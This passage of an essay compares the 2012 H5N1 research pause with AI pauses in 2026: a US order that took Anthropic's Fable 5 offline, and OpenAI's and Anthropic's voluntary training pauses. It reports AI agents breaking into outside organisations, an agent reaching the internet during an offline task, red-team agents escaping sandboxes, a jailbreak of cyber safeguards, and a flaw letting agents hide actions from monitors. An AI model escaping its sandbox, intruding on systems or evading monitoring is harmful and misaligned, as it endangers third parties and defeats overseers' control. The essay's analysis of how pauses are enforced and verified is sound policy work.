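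This probably explains why nobody set a firm condition for ending the pause. Setting one would have required the participants to agree that the work should resume once the condition was met, and they had not agreed on that. They could agree to keep talking, so the pause continued from one meeting to the next.

### Who could resume in January 2013

The researchers themselves decided that they had waited long enough. All 39 original signatories and one more signed a letter on the subject, published on 23 January 2013. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) declared in the letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, that the aims of the pause "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They wrote that scientists with approval from their governments and institutions could resume the work, but that those in countries that had not yet reached a decision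 should not. The second group included scientists in the United States and those doing US-funded research abroad.

CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that the researchers thought the Netherlands, China and, in principle, the rest of the European Union were ready for the work to resume. Japan was still reviewing its policy. Fouchier said the group had not waited for the US government because nobody knew how long it would take. Within a few weeks, once his Dutch laboratory was ready, he planned to restart only the H5N1 work that the NIH did not fund. Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules.

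Two days after the letter, NIH director Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci (2013) confirmed in *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium* that US-funded researchers at home and overseas had agreed to hold off until the government finished its funding rules. The rules came out on 21 February, but not all of these researchers could resume work immediately. According to Epstein, a proposal had to meet seven criteria, including that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question. Officials above the funding agency then had to approve it.

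Critics thought that even January was too soon. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. Nature agreed in an editorial that such an analysis was still missing. The people who declared that the pause had met its aims also wanted to resume the research, and no outside body was responsible for checking their judgement.

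In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped paying for experiments expected to make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous in mammals, unless an agency head found the work urgently necessary. The funding pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The health department issued its version in December 2017, more than three years later.

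### Was there a breach?

None of these accounts reports a breach of the 2012 pause. But nobody inspected the laboratories, and even people close to the matter could verify little. *The H5N1 Moratorium Controversy and Debate*, an mBio editorial (Casadevall and Shenk, 2012), said that after more than eight months experimental work had "presumably not resumed".

Publications are not much help in detecting a breach either. *The Fatality Burden*, in The Scientist, recounts that a Chinese team published related experiments on hybrid flu viruses in May 2013, four months after the pause ended. The paper is not evidence of a breach, because its publication date does not show when the team did the work. But it does show that an outsider relying on journals might have learned of a breach only after the pause was over.

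The one obvious precedent is the pause scientists called for in 1974 on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security* states that researchers observed it worldwide, but there, too, the evidence is mostly that nobody reported a violation.

### Why it probably held

Assuming the researchers did comply with the pause, funding explains much of why. The best evidence is that the order in which they resumed work depended on who funded them. Fauci had predicted in December that researchers without NIH grants would resume first. A scientist who defied the NIH over one project risked losing support for everything else in the laboratory, and these experiments were a small part of flu research.

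But funding can't fully explain why Fouchier kept to the pause. By the summer of 2012 he had reassuring advice from the Dutch experts, some money from outside the NIH, and a public position that the pause should end. As far as anyone knows, he still waited almost six months, until his colleagues agreed to end it. He may have been protecting his American grants. He also had a reputation to protect in a small field, where resuming work alone would have been embarrassing. Governments could also have responded with the legal restrictions that the pause was partly meant to avoid.

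The rewards for breaking the pause were also modest. The two leading groups had already produced and published the first result. A rival who secretly did the next experiment would have had to publish it to get scientific credit, which would have raised questions about when the work was done. The small number of laboratories made agreement easier to reach, but that alone can't have been decisive, since the nuclear moratorium involved only three countries and one of them still broke it.

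Frontier AI developers are few as well, but they have no equivalent of the NIH. The NIH could support a pause without losing income, while an AI company's investors stand to lose money when the company pauses. Cloud companies and chip suppliers could in principle cut a developer off, but some of them own stakes in AI companies or build competing models. A government would have to use legal powers or its own contracts to get the leverage that the NIH had through grants.

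Reputation matters to AI companies because they need customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. It may be enough to keep a company paused past its announced end date, and Anthropic has said it may extend its own training delay. The fear of harsher rules is probably the motive that carries over best from the H5N1 pause to AI, since a company, like Fouchier, might accept a short voluntary stop to avoid a compulsory one.

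The comparison is weakest on rewards. A flu researcher who paused kept a salary and could work on something else, whereas an AI company must keep paying for idle chips while rivals may be catching up. An AI company could also benefit from cheating without publishing anything. It could use a secretly trained model internally to speed up its own research, or sell the model months later without saying when it was trained.

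## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

The NIH could hold flu researchers to their pause because it paid for much of their work. The US government had little of that leverage over Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted as a supplier. On 12 June 2026 the government used export-control law instead, and that evening Anthropic switched off its two newest models, including Fable 5, for all customers worldwide. Fable 5 was offline for almost 19 days while Anthropic's rivals kept selling their models.

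### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

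Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect at once. Its main instruction, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, was that "until further notice" Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to any foreign destination or to any foreign person, wherever that person was.

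Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). By 9:26 p.m., Amazon Web Services, which also sells access to Anthropic's models, was telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in all regions (IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) has a copy of the notice). The most precise record of the shutdown comes from Willison (2026), a software developer who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and the next attempt failed.

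Willison therefore lost access about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Notion, which builds AI models into its note-taking software, reported at 11:04 p.m. that it had disabled Fable 5, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, says both models were off worldwide by midnight. By that account, the halt took less than seven hours to impose on everyone.

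| Date and time (Eastern) | Since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | −3 days | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | 0 | The order arrives |
| 8:50 p.m. | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic announces the suspension |
| 9:59 p.m. | 4 h 38 min | Willison's access fails |
| 11:04 p.m. | 5 h 43 min | Notion reports that it has disabled Fable 5 |
| 26 June | 14 days | The government lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
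| 30 June | 18 days | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | 19 days | Fable 5 returns |

Accounts put the outage at 18 or 19 days because some count to the lifting of the controls and others to Fable 5's return. The outage itself lasted between 18 and 19 days. Every, a technology newsletter, says access came back at 3:30 on 1 July, presumably in the afternoon. That would mean Willison was without the model for 18 days and about 17 and a half hours. Notion's users were without it for 18 days and 19 hours.

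None of these accounts reports a breach. Foreign users must have kept using Fable 5 for some hours after the order took effect, but nobody seems to have treated this as a violation. If Anthropic had quietly restored the service, any customer could have noticed within a minute by running a script like Willison's. Outsiders had no similar way to check use inside the company, where the order barred foreign employees from both models but let American employees continue.

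### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But he applied the licence requirement to every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic then cut off Americans too.

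Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A website can estimate where a visitor is from their internet address, but the order covered foreign nationals inside the US, such as a French engineer in California, and did not cover an American on holiday in Paris. Many people also used the models through another company's product, such as Notion, so Anthropic might not have known who they were. Checking passports for what the company described as hundreds of millions of users would have taken far longer than one evening. Because letting a foreign national through carried the threat of criminal penalties, the safe way to comply was to shut out everybody.

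The order took a tool away from cyber defenders when officials thought defences needed strengthening. Mythos 5's users were organisations that Anthropic had chosen to help defend computer systems, and the order cut them off too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. On the first day, an administration official had said that the model must stay locked down until the government's own security apparatus was hardened, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

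The ban on foreign employees could have caused similar trouble. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the model's weights might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The ban evidently didn't prevent a repair, but the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions two weeks later.

That exemption came in a second letter, on 26 June, which targeted the order better. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations and allowed them and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic only had to recognise a known organisation, which is much easier than establishing each person's nationality. If officials had drawn up such a list before the emergency, they might have spared those defenders two weeks without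 the model.

### Export law and a model that never left its servers

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without the public consultation a general rule would require. The Commerce Department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, the department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and its power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach certain foreign military intelligence users.

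It was doubtful whether either power covered ordinary use of Fable 5. Customers used it over the internet, while the weights stayed on servers controlled by Anthropic or its partners. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

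Commerce might have avoided part of this problem by controlling particular dangerous outputs, since a foreign user clearly receives those. But the letter named the two models and did not identify any outputs, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework, but he was less sure that it could justify a blanket ban, because that depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

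One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it without waiting for a court. Defying it to test whether it was lawful could have led to a criminal case, which would have been very costly for a company that had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $900 billion. Legal uncertainty did not slow the withdrawal, although it would presumably matter more to a company that thought a halt would ruin it.

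### How dangerous was the flaw?

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it wasn't an obvious enemy. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and turned to export controls only when it refused. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

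Anthropic called the finding minor. On 12 June it said the jailbreak had exposed a few simple, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. At the end of the month it reported that, in its own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 could all identify the same flaws. It also reported that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which it had not mentioned in its first statement. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

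Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other people could check much of it because the models Anthropic named were available to customers. By 14 June, two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The comparison shows that the results in Amazon's report were not special to Fable 5, but it doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Officials may have been more worried about what else a jailbreak could reach, since Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow and that nobody had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of the model's dangerous abilities. It also said that some jailbreak would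 probably always exist for any model, so this standard would stop almost every new release in the industry.

Just Security, a legal site, noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The government also reportedly had no plan to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Anthropic was right that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, they lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. Singling out Fable 5 made sense if it was much more dangerous than its rivals, but no published evidence establishes that.

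Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that he had been right. His reaction doesn't show why Lutnick issued it, but an emergency power is harder to defend when the government uses it against a company it is already fighting.

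### What ended the suspension

Lutnick had described how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but nobody had published a test the company could pass to end the restrictions. Its technical staff met officials almost every day. Over the following two weeks, they examined Amazon's report together, and Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for forbidden requests and answers. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

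The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, their view gives little support to the suspension, because it also applies to the safeguards in place on 12 June.

By 26 June Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5's approved users. The more dangerous model therefore came back first, which makes sense given that its users had been approved. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic promised in return to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious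 use it found, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable new models.

None of these accounts mentions the government finishing the hardening of its systems, the condition the unnamed official had given on the first day. The suspension ended because of a new classifier and some promises, and perhaps also because it was starting to hurt the government. Several news outlets thought industry criticism and fear of foreign competitors had swayed officials, although The Next Web cautions that this was analysis, not an official explanation. Rozenshtein had predicted in the first week that the government would want a quick settlement, since a long ban might shake confidence in the American AI industry. As with the ash limit in 2010, a technical change helped regulators justify ending a halt they were already under pressure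 to end.

Mythos 5 returned only partly on 1 July. The Tech Portal reported that only a limited number of vetted American organisations could use it, and that Anthropic was still talking to the government about restoring it to other partners at home and abroad. An informal limit therefore remained after the legal one ended, though Mythos 5 had never been on general sale.

### What customers did in the meantime

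Many customers could switch to another Anthropic model because the order covered only two. When Willison's script failed, the error message recommended Opus 4.8. Notion switched automated agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 the same evening. Others were slower to adapt. Netlify, a web-hosting company, was reporting failed requests to Fable 5 at 4:25 the next morning, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

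Some users saved up work instead. Staff at Every kept a list of things to try when Fable 5 came back, and later published it as a library of 13 prompts.

The evidence that customers left for other companies is weaker. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, a blog post by Kilo, which sells a programming tool, said that since the order the Chinese model MiniMax M3 had become the third most popular among Kilo's users on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many developers. But Kilo was promoting these alternatives, and a ranking from after the order can't show a change without an earlier ranking to compare it with.

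Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) suggests that lower prices explain much of the shift to Chinese models. Those models went from about 2% of OpenRouter's usage in mid-2025 to more than half by June 2026, and had been growing rapidly since March. Developers were moving easier tasks to them because they were cheaper. The suspension may have led some customers to switch sooner, but these figures can't show how many.

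The figures from after Fable 5's return don't settle the matter either. Willison reproduces July billing data from Ramp, a corporate card provider. Opus 4.8 received 28% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic models, and Fable 5 came third, behind Sonnet 4.6 at 8.3%. Some customers may have stayed with the model they switched to in June. Willison thinks the data support a simpler explanation, that Fable 5 was expensive, and after 7 July subscribers had to pay for it separately through usage credits.

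Outside the United States, politicians reacted more strongly than many companies did. According to Fortune (2026), Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found large European firms reluctant to give up foreign suppliers. That summer, the German software company SAP said relying entirely on local infrastructure might not be practical or desirable.

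Even a small shift to open models such as M3 would make a later emergency halt harder to carry out, because neither MiniMax nor the US government can switch off M3 on customers' own hardware as easily as Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

### One government and one company

The R Street Institute argued that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, as with goods that inspectors can count and trace. A hosted model like Fable 5 has such a chokepoint in its servers. People could reach the model only through Anthropic or a few partners such as Amazon, and Anthropic could have all access cut off within hours. This is good evidence that a government can quickly stop one company within its jurisdiction from offering one model. The government ended the halt, so it is unknown how long it would have held.

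Anthropic also gave up much less than it would in a general halt. It kept its other products, and the order didn't stop it from training new models. Customers could turn to other models, which must have reduced the pressure to lift the restrictions. If every frontier developer had stopped at once, far more customers would have complained, and any developer that restarted would have had customers waiting.

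The closest evidence about a second company comes from OpenAI. On 26 June it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked for this limited release. For a few days, the two leading American rivals were both restricting their newest models at the government's request or order. But OpenAI was delaying a wider launch it expected within weeks, and didn't have to withdraw anything customers already relied on.

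No other government had to stop anything. Britain and the rest of Europe lost access to Claude Fable 5 whether they agreed with Lutnick or not, and China had no part in the decision. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a new programming model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 12 June, the day Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic.

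## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The June order stopped Anthropic from offering two models but left it free to train new ones. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training without being ordered to. OpenAI's widest pause ended within 11 days, and Anthropic's longest was due to last at least six weeks. No rival had agreed to join them, and each company decided for itself when to start again.

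### OpenAI's pauses in the summer

Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece, letting some of it resume and holding the rest until they had changed it.

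In a separate measure announced on 18 August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. RL is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for how well it did. OpenAI counted RL runs on its most advanced models among its riskiest work because a model may have access to tools and networks while it is learning.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run. Staff used smaller runs in the meantime to check the safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. The large run was still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI gave no start date in its announcement.

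Much of the work on Astra, OpenAI's next major model, had stopped too. On 7 August the company had concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it would delay the release. On 18 August a significant number of Astra and cyber-related projects were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Projects that already met it continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to the more secure systems first.

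In August, OpenAI had several overlapping pauses, with different start dates and different rules about what could continue. In September, it pointed out that it had not halted all research.

### The September pause and its disputed date

On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline reached the live internet during a training task. OpenAI stopped that training run and afterwards paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's incident report, in which the company also ruled out further training of the model involved.

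This was much broader than the August pause. Customers could presumably still use OpenAI's products, because the company later said it had restarted RL training and "internal inference".

Press reports date the incident to either 2 or 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated story, gives 2 September, which is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps a dropped zero. IANS took 20 September from OpenAI's incident report. That date fits OpenAI's later statement, as quoted by The Tribune, that training had resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days.

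The figure of 11 days counts from the day OpenAI stopped the first run, so it may overstate the length of the wider pause. IANS reported the wider pause on 27 September, which means it lasted between 4 and 11 days. If OpenAI took several days to decide on it, most of the company's frontier training continued during that time under the network controls that had just failed.

### Anthropic's pause and its delay

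Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. At the end of August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI safety standards, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and said companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent incidents.

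On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks had time to keep up.

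Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that this precaution was meant to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

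Some training continued. Amodei wrote in a footnote to his essay that smaller-scale work would recover part of the lost time but far from all of it, according to *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a report on the announcement in the Russian magazine Profile.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL on the latest models meant for release | Research that met the new security rules | Two weeks | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
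| OpenAI, largest RL run | One planned run | Smaller runs and evaluations | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments and external cyber evaluations | Other training | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Probably customers' use | 11 days at most | Gap closed and further security tests |
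| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale work | At least six weeks | Anthropic satisfied with its progress on safety |

### Who decided that it was safe to resume

OpenAI's September pause had the clearest exit condition. The company said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses). It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways. Before restarting training, OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It also barred internet access for frontier training.

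The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software depends on. Brotli's developers released updated versions after OpenAI told them about it. The pause lasted at most 11 days and still led to repairs, which suggests that engineers could accomplish a good deal in a halt that short.

But the condition did not specify how much testing was enough. OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit without its monitors noticing. There could still be routes that were harder to exploit, or that the monitors would notice. A company could reasonably decide to train under those conditions, but OpenAI alone decided how much risk to accept.

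On 18 August OpenAI said it had added controls to isolate its riskier work from the internet, and that some research had resumed under them. On 20 September another agent reached the internet, which OpenAI admitted its safety case had assumed could not happen. The incident was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but by OpenAI's own account the controls it had resumed training under were not good enough.

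OpenAI also introduced a way to make very short stops. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If this works, OpenAI could halt a single run about an hour after the system detects a problem. The rule is stricter than the conditions for the longer pauses, because staff have to stop when they are unsure.

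Anthropic's delay will last until at least January, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The company has set no test for that progress, so nobody outside it can say in advance what would be enough. As with the flu researchers in 2013, the people who will judge whether the work can resume also want to resume it.

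### What outsiders could see

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and said so publicly on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed the restart earlier. If that is right, the public learned that the 11-day pause had ended 22 days after the fact, and until then anyone relying on OpenAI's September statement would have thought that training of its most advanced models was still paused.

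OpenAI broke no promise by staying quiet, because it had promised only to meet certain conditions before it resumed, not to announce the date. The government or some outside evaluators may have known. But if Anthropic and Google had agreed to stop for three weeks as long as OpenAI did too, a 22-day delay would have kept them from learning of OpenAI's restart until their own halt was over, unless they had another way to detect the training. In the meantime, they would have had to either trust OpenAI or assume it had restarted.

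The companies disclosed the other pauses with varying speed and detail. OpenAI described its two-week August pause in the past tense and gave no dates. If the pause was over by 18 August, it had begun no later than 4 August. The public had learned on 7 August that OpenAI was pausing some work on Astra, but had heard nothing more before 18 August. The September pause was still in force when it became public, within a week of the incident. Anthropic disclosed its delay in the month when pretraining was due to begin.

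Companies were also slow to discover or disclose what their own models had done. Anthropic found the three intrusions only when staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. KTVU also describes an attempt by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, an independent research lab, thought the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempt to the company. Outsiders would have much less evidence of a training run that stays inside its own data centre than of an attack on a public website.

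Two outside nonprofits that evaluate AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced that it had resumed training, they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the nonprofits had not verified the fixes, so their review did not confirm that OpenAI was ready to restart.

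This may improve. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the access an employee has. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to do the same. An embedded evaluator should be able to tell whether a big pretraining run has started, unless the company conceals it. Whether rivals would find out depends on what the evaluator may pass on and how quickly.

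### What rivals did

No other company had promised to stop when OpenAI or Anthropic did, so a rival that kept training was a non-participant rather than a defector. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump had rejected a general slowdown in September and that Chinese state media had attacked the idea as a way to hold China back. A company that paused could therefore expect its competitors to keep training.

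Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Gemini 4 Neon came out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Critics of Anthropic's delay complained that Google was speeding ahead while Amodei asked the government to slow everyone down.

The dates don't fit that complaint very well. All four models came out after OpenAI had resumed training and before Anthropic announced its delay. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November but didn't give the day. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, the original start date was 20 November or later, and even Neon came out before the delay began. A longer delay would put the original date earlier in the month.

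Even a release during a rival's pause would be little evidence of how much training a company was doing at the time. A company usually finishes most of a model's training well before launch, then tests the model and prepares the hardware to serve customers. It might bring a launch forward to win customers from a competitor in trouble without having trained anything faster. It could also put extra chips into a training run during the pause and release nothing for months. Finding out whether it had done so would require records of how it used its chips before, during and after the pause.

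The best evidence about a developer's pace comes from Anthropic, which let METR review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That year includes both of OpenAI's pauses, but a twelve-month comparison cannot show whether Anthropic hurried during 11 days in September. METR's researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI assistance.

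The short time also limits how much a rival could speed up. A company already using all its chips would have to buy or rent more, or take them from other work. Over 11 days, it would gain mainly by continuing as before while its competitor was paused.

### How much a pause costs

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks while its rivals kept up their usual speed, it would lose 12 to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese companies and close to half of a three-month lead over an American rival. On the same assumptions, a company that paused for 11 days would lose 3 to 6% of its lead over Chinese companies. These are upper estimates, since both OpenAI and Anthropic kept doing some research.

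METR's finding, however, suggests that a halt of a fixed length means giving up more progress as AI research gets faster. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic would lose as much improvement in six weeks now as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year ago, though the danger the halt is meant to contain may be growing faster as well.

OpenAI said that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much the pauses cost. It estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference being monitored. That expense continues long after a pause ends, so over a year it could easily exceed the cost of two idle weeks. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI also called off the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Earlier that month, it had said it would not sell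 shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. This is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because the price had been volatile since the listing and had already been recovering for several days, and the announcement came in a long essay about many other things. But the shares would probably not have risen that much if investors had thought that Anthropic would lose its place among the leaders by waiting six weeks.

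### What the pauses say about a compulsory halt

An optimist could take these pauses as proof that frontier developers can stop for weeks without losing more than they can bear. Two fierce competitors paused in the same year, without waiting for each other and without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused again within weeks of ending its first pause, so it evidently hadn't found the first one ruinous. The argument that competition makes any unilateral stop impossible now looks wrong, at least for stops of a few weeks.

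Sceptics can answer that the companies stopped only what they were willing to stop, for as long as they wanted. OpenAI's policy is to slow down or stop whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and OpenAI decides what is unacceptable. A company can also change its policy. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but this too depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

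Some critics dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. That explanation fits Anthropic's delay less well, because the company announced it after selling the shares. It fits OpenAI poorly, because OpenAI put off its own listing. OpenAI also had a practical reason to pause in September, since it did not yet know what else its agents could get past.

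The sceptics are right that the evidence is limited. Companies choose to pause when they find it worthwhile, so voluntary pauses will tend to look less burdensome than compulsory ones. In both of OpenAI's pauses, the danger came from its own systems, and further incidents would have hurt the company. A company would have much less reason to cooperate if a government ordered it to stop because of a fault in a competitor's model, or because of a danger the company thought exaggerated. The companies also seem to have kept their customer products running during the pauses, and those products bring in most of their revenue.

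Still, the optimists have the stronger case on technical feasibility. OpenAI was able to stop most of its frontier training and restart it within 11 days without evident lasting damage. After that, a company would struggle to argue that it technically cannot comply with a two-week order, though it could still argue that the order is unfair or that its rivals will cheat.

Anthropic may provide a harder test in January. If it is dissatisfied with its safety work and extends the delay while Google keeps releasing models, it will lose more of its lead each week without an incident forcing it to wait. If it starts on time, outsiders will have to trust its judgment that the work was good enough, unless the embedded evaluators are free to disagree publicly.

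## How soon someone could break a general AI halt, and what they would gain

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused work on chips they controlled. A general halt would have to cover every data centre that could train a frontier model, including some whose owners wanted to carry on. One of those owners could probably restart a training run within a day. But four weeks of cheating would usually gain a developer only about four weeks of progress. That is much less than American developers' lead over Chinese ones, though it could decide a race between two American companies.

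### Where the chips are

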